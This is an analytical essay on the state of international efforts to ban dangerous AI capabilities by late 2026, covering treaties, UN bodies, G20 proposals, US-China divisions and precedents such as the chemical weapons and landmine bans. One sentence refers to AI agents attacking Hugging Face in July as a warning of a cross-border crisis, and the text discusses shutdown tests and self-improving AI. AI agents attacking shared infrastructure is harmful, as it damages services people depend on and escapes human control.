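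A human rights treaty is also an awkward place for a rule on viruses or self-replication, and this one's reach is uneven. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate it, but none were from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, so China was not among them. The United States signed under President Biden, but the treaty does not bind a state until that state ratifies it.

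The United Nations has a wider membership, but neither of the AI initiatives its General Assembly created in August 2025 can make rules. A Scientific Panel of 40 experts assesses the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue lets governments discuss how to govern it. Both deal only with civilian AI. The panel could still help if American and Chinese officials both accepted its account of the risks, because they would otherwise argue about the facts before they could discuss prohibitions.

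UN officials have asked for more than the institutions can deliver. In September, Volker Türk called for red lines that would be prohibitions, but his speech is not legally binding. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 24 November for a "globally inclusive framework" on AI risks. Such a framework could contain prohibitions, but it could equally consist of reports and meetings.

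A group of governments made a more specific proposal during the General Assembly in September, apparently on the initiative of Finland and Norway. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission among its supporters, while The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) puts the number of countries at 20. The governments called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. If they carried this out, developers would face something like the EU's testing duties in many more countries. The proposal is not a ban, but test results would put a government in a much better position to impose one.

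Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and AI minister, Evan Solomon, have proposed an institution called the Technology Stability Board. *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes Solomon's talks with other governments in September. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 3 December he was still urging them to set something up very quickly.

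The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney once chaired. That board has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. It brings regulators and central banks together to monitor risks and agree on standards, which each country then has to put into its own law. An AI board of the same kind could agree on one test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons and compare the results across countries, but it could not ban a model that failed. This is much less than the *Global Call* proposes. However, governments could create the board without years of ratification, and any later prohibition would need a common test.

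Britain's proposal is a "Manchester Compact", which it hopes to agree on during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
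- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of the four guardrails prohibits a particular system, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham's phrase "a line in the sand" suggests a red line. The guardrail on stepping in could become a prohibition if negotiators added a ban on releasing any system that fails a shutdown test. As it stands, a developer could probably satisfy it with a promise. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 summit, and these may be more precise.

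Britain plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A government that fears losing investment has reason to prefer that order. But if every government waits for the others, none will have a working law to offer as a model. Negotiators can learn more from the EU's experience with the AI Act, including its mistakes, than from another set of principles.

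The table shows how little of this would prohibit anything.

| Initiative | Stage by 5 December 2026 | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty open for signature since 2024 | Binds its parties to general duties; asks them to consider bans |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Created in 2025 | Assesses evidence and holds discussions |
| Türk's call | Speech in September | Asks for prohibitions but creates none |
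| Joint statement linked to Finland and Norway | Published in September | Seeks mandatory testing and perhaps an oversight body |
| Technology Stability Board | Canadian proposal | Would probably monitor risks and agree on standards |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | Seeks human control, disclosure and outside checks |

### The United States and China

The United States has opposed even the modest proposals. The Canadian Press reported that it rejected any push to regulate AI at the UN in September. It had already declined to sign an international statement at the 2025 Paris AI summit. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US, as G20 president this year, has asked the other members not to create any new institution for governing AI.

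Stan points out that this is an objection to procedure. Washington is trying to prevent the creation of bodies that might write rules, rather than offering weaker rules that others could bargain over. The G20 cannot bind any country, but governments cite its agreed texts when they act at home, so a sentence in one of those texts opposing new institutions could help those who want no action. Canada signalled in September that it would argue for more attention to safety.

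Some Europeans hope that American politics will change this. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has since renewed its push for a global agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wants to discuss the subject with Congress, though she expects it to take time.

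A treaty would take a long time. The president decides whether to sign one, and two-thirds of the Senate must then approve it, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. A Democratic majority would fall far short of that without Republican support. An ordinary American law could achieve more. If Congress required OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to pass a public test before releasing a model, the law would bind most of the world's leading developers. President Trump could veto it, but passing it would still be easier than getting a treaty from a president who opposes new AI institutions.

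China is friendlier to international institutions, at least those in which it has influence. It favours a central role for the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. But it has not offered to allow foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the US and China have moved further apart this year. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles to the Manchester Compact.

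Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, reports the AI100 project's view that rules on AI risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate, and that five years of talks have brought no progress. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is a little more hopeful. It advises readers not to rule the two presidents out either, since fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting.

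The United States and China have made a little progress, affirming in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up anything it wanted, which suggests looking next for other limits that would require no sacrifice from either. Neither government gains if a terrorist makes a virus with a chatbot, so each could accept a ban on publicly available AI helping people make biological weapons, even if it distrusted the other. A ban on self-improving AI would be much harder to agree on, because each expects an economic and military advantage from building it first and would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

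### Chemical weapons, landmines and the ozone layer

Supporters of an AI treaty often cite earlier bans that succeeded. Three of the most popular examples differ in whether the great powers joined and in how violations could be detected.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Its inspectors visit military sites and chemical plants, and in 2023 they confirmed that states had destroyed every declared stockpile. Advocates of AI red lines would most like to repeat this precedent.

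Chemical weapons are physically easier to inspect than AI models, though. The declared stockpiles came to more than 70,000 tonnes, and destroying them took special plants and many years. The weights of a large AI model fit on a few disks, and a developer can delete one copy in front of an inspector and keep another. The ban has also failed at times, as when Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Any party may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has ever done so. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the text, even though the great powers had come to see chemical weapons as less useful than other arms, and officials in Washington and Beijing do not see advanced AI that way.

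The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, suggests that a few determined governments can move quickly. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other states to sign a ban within fourteen months, and 122 did. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The convention has no inspection body, so it relies on national reports and on campaigners who check them. Even so, the trade in these mines almost disappeared.

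The ban has proved less durable under threat. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave because they feared Russia.

An AI treaty without the great powers would also protect its members less than the Ottawa mine ban treaty does. If a country bans mines, its farmers are safer whatever Russia does, because its own army stops laying them. But banning dangerous AI models at home doesn't protect a country from a virus that someone made with a foreign model. The Ottawa approach therefore suits the proposed bans on uses such as mass surveillance, where each government's restraint protects its own people, better than it suits the bans on capabilities.

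The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators. Every state eventually joined, and the ozone layer is recovering. The United States, a major producer, supported the agreement early, partly because its companies were developing substitutes. Parties agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

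Scientists could detect violations of the ban on the chemical CFC-11 by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted and the emissions fell. Unsafe AI models leave no such physical trace, and monitoring computing power shows at most that someone is training a model, not what it will be able to do.

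Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and release advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is plausible for rules about procedure. An auditor can check whether a company registered its training run, gave testers access and waited for their report. Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder. A workable treaty would therefore probably consist mostly of duties to register, test and admit inspectors, with a short list of test results that would keep a model off the market.

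### A trade rule for a group of states

A group of states could copy the Montreal Protocol's restriction on trade with non-members sooner than any other part of it. The Beijing scientists similarly suggested tying market access to an audit of each country's rules. A simpler version would apply to companies. Members would agree on a test and close their markets to any model that fails it or whose developer refuses to have it tested.

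Suppose the EU and twenty other countries do this, and an American developer earns 40% of its €50 billion in revenue from them. Complying costs €1 billion a year, while refusing costs €20 billion in lost sales, so the developer complies. If the EU acted alone and accounted for 20% of the revenue, refusing would still cost €10 billion. In this example, the other countries matter mainly because they make political retaliation harder. The United States might answer a European rule with tariffs, but it would find it harder to punish twenty-one governments at once.

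A trade rule would not deter government laboratories or developers who give their models away and so have no sales to lose. A company could also offer a less restricted version of its model outside the group, so the rule should cover the model itself as well as the service sold to the group's residents. For example, a company that released an unsafe model anywhere would lose access to the group's markets for all its products. That demand would be severe, and the United States would certainly call it interference. A group that wanted to avoid a trade war could start by closing its markets only to the unsafe model.

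A group of this kind is probably the most realistic route to binding prohibitions on capabilities in the next few years. The EU has the legislation and the market, and the signatories of September's statement have already endorsed mandatory testing. The group would not stop China or the United States from building whatever they liked in secret. But it would give most commercial developers a reason to pass the same test, and a wider treaty could build on rules already tried in practice.

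Schwab and colleagues cite a more pessimistic forecast from Chatham House, a British think tank, that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July was a warning of such a crisis, but so far it has led to more statements than law. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Walton (2026) argue that governments should not wait, because the warnings from the heads of AI companies already warrant urgent international legal efforts.

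### The end-2026 deadline

Governments will not meet the deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. With 26 days left, they have no agreed list of red lines and no body to enforce them. Britain's compact is a project for 2027, and the framework that Guterres requested would not be due until next November.

The campaign allowed fifteen months, one more than Axworthy gave the states that banned landmines, so its deadline was not absurd when set. But a government led the landmine effort, anyone could recognise a landmine, and the signatories managed without inspectors. The campaign also wanted verification, for capabilities that experts still struggle to define. That makes its task closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took more than ten years.

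The G20's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). They could still endorse a principle, such as human control over AI, but the United States, as host, has spent the autumn asking them not to create anything that could enforce it.
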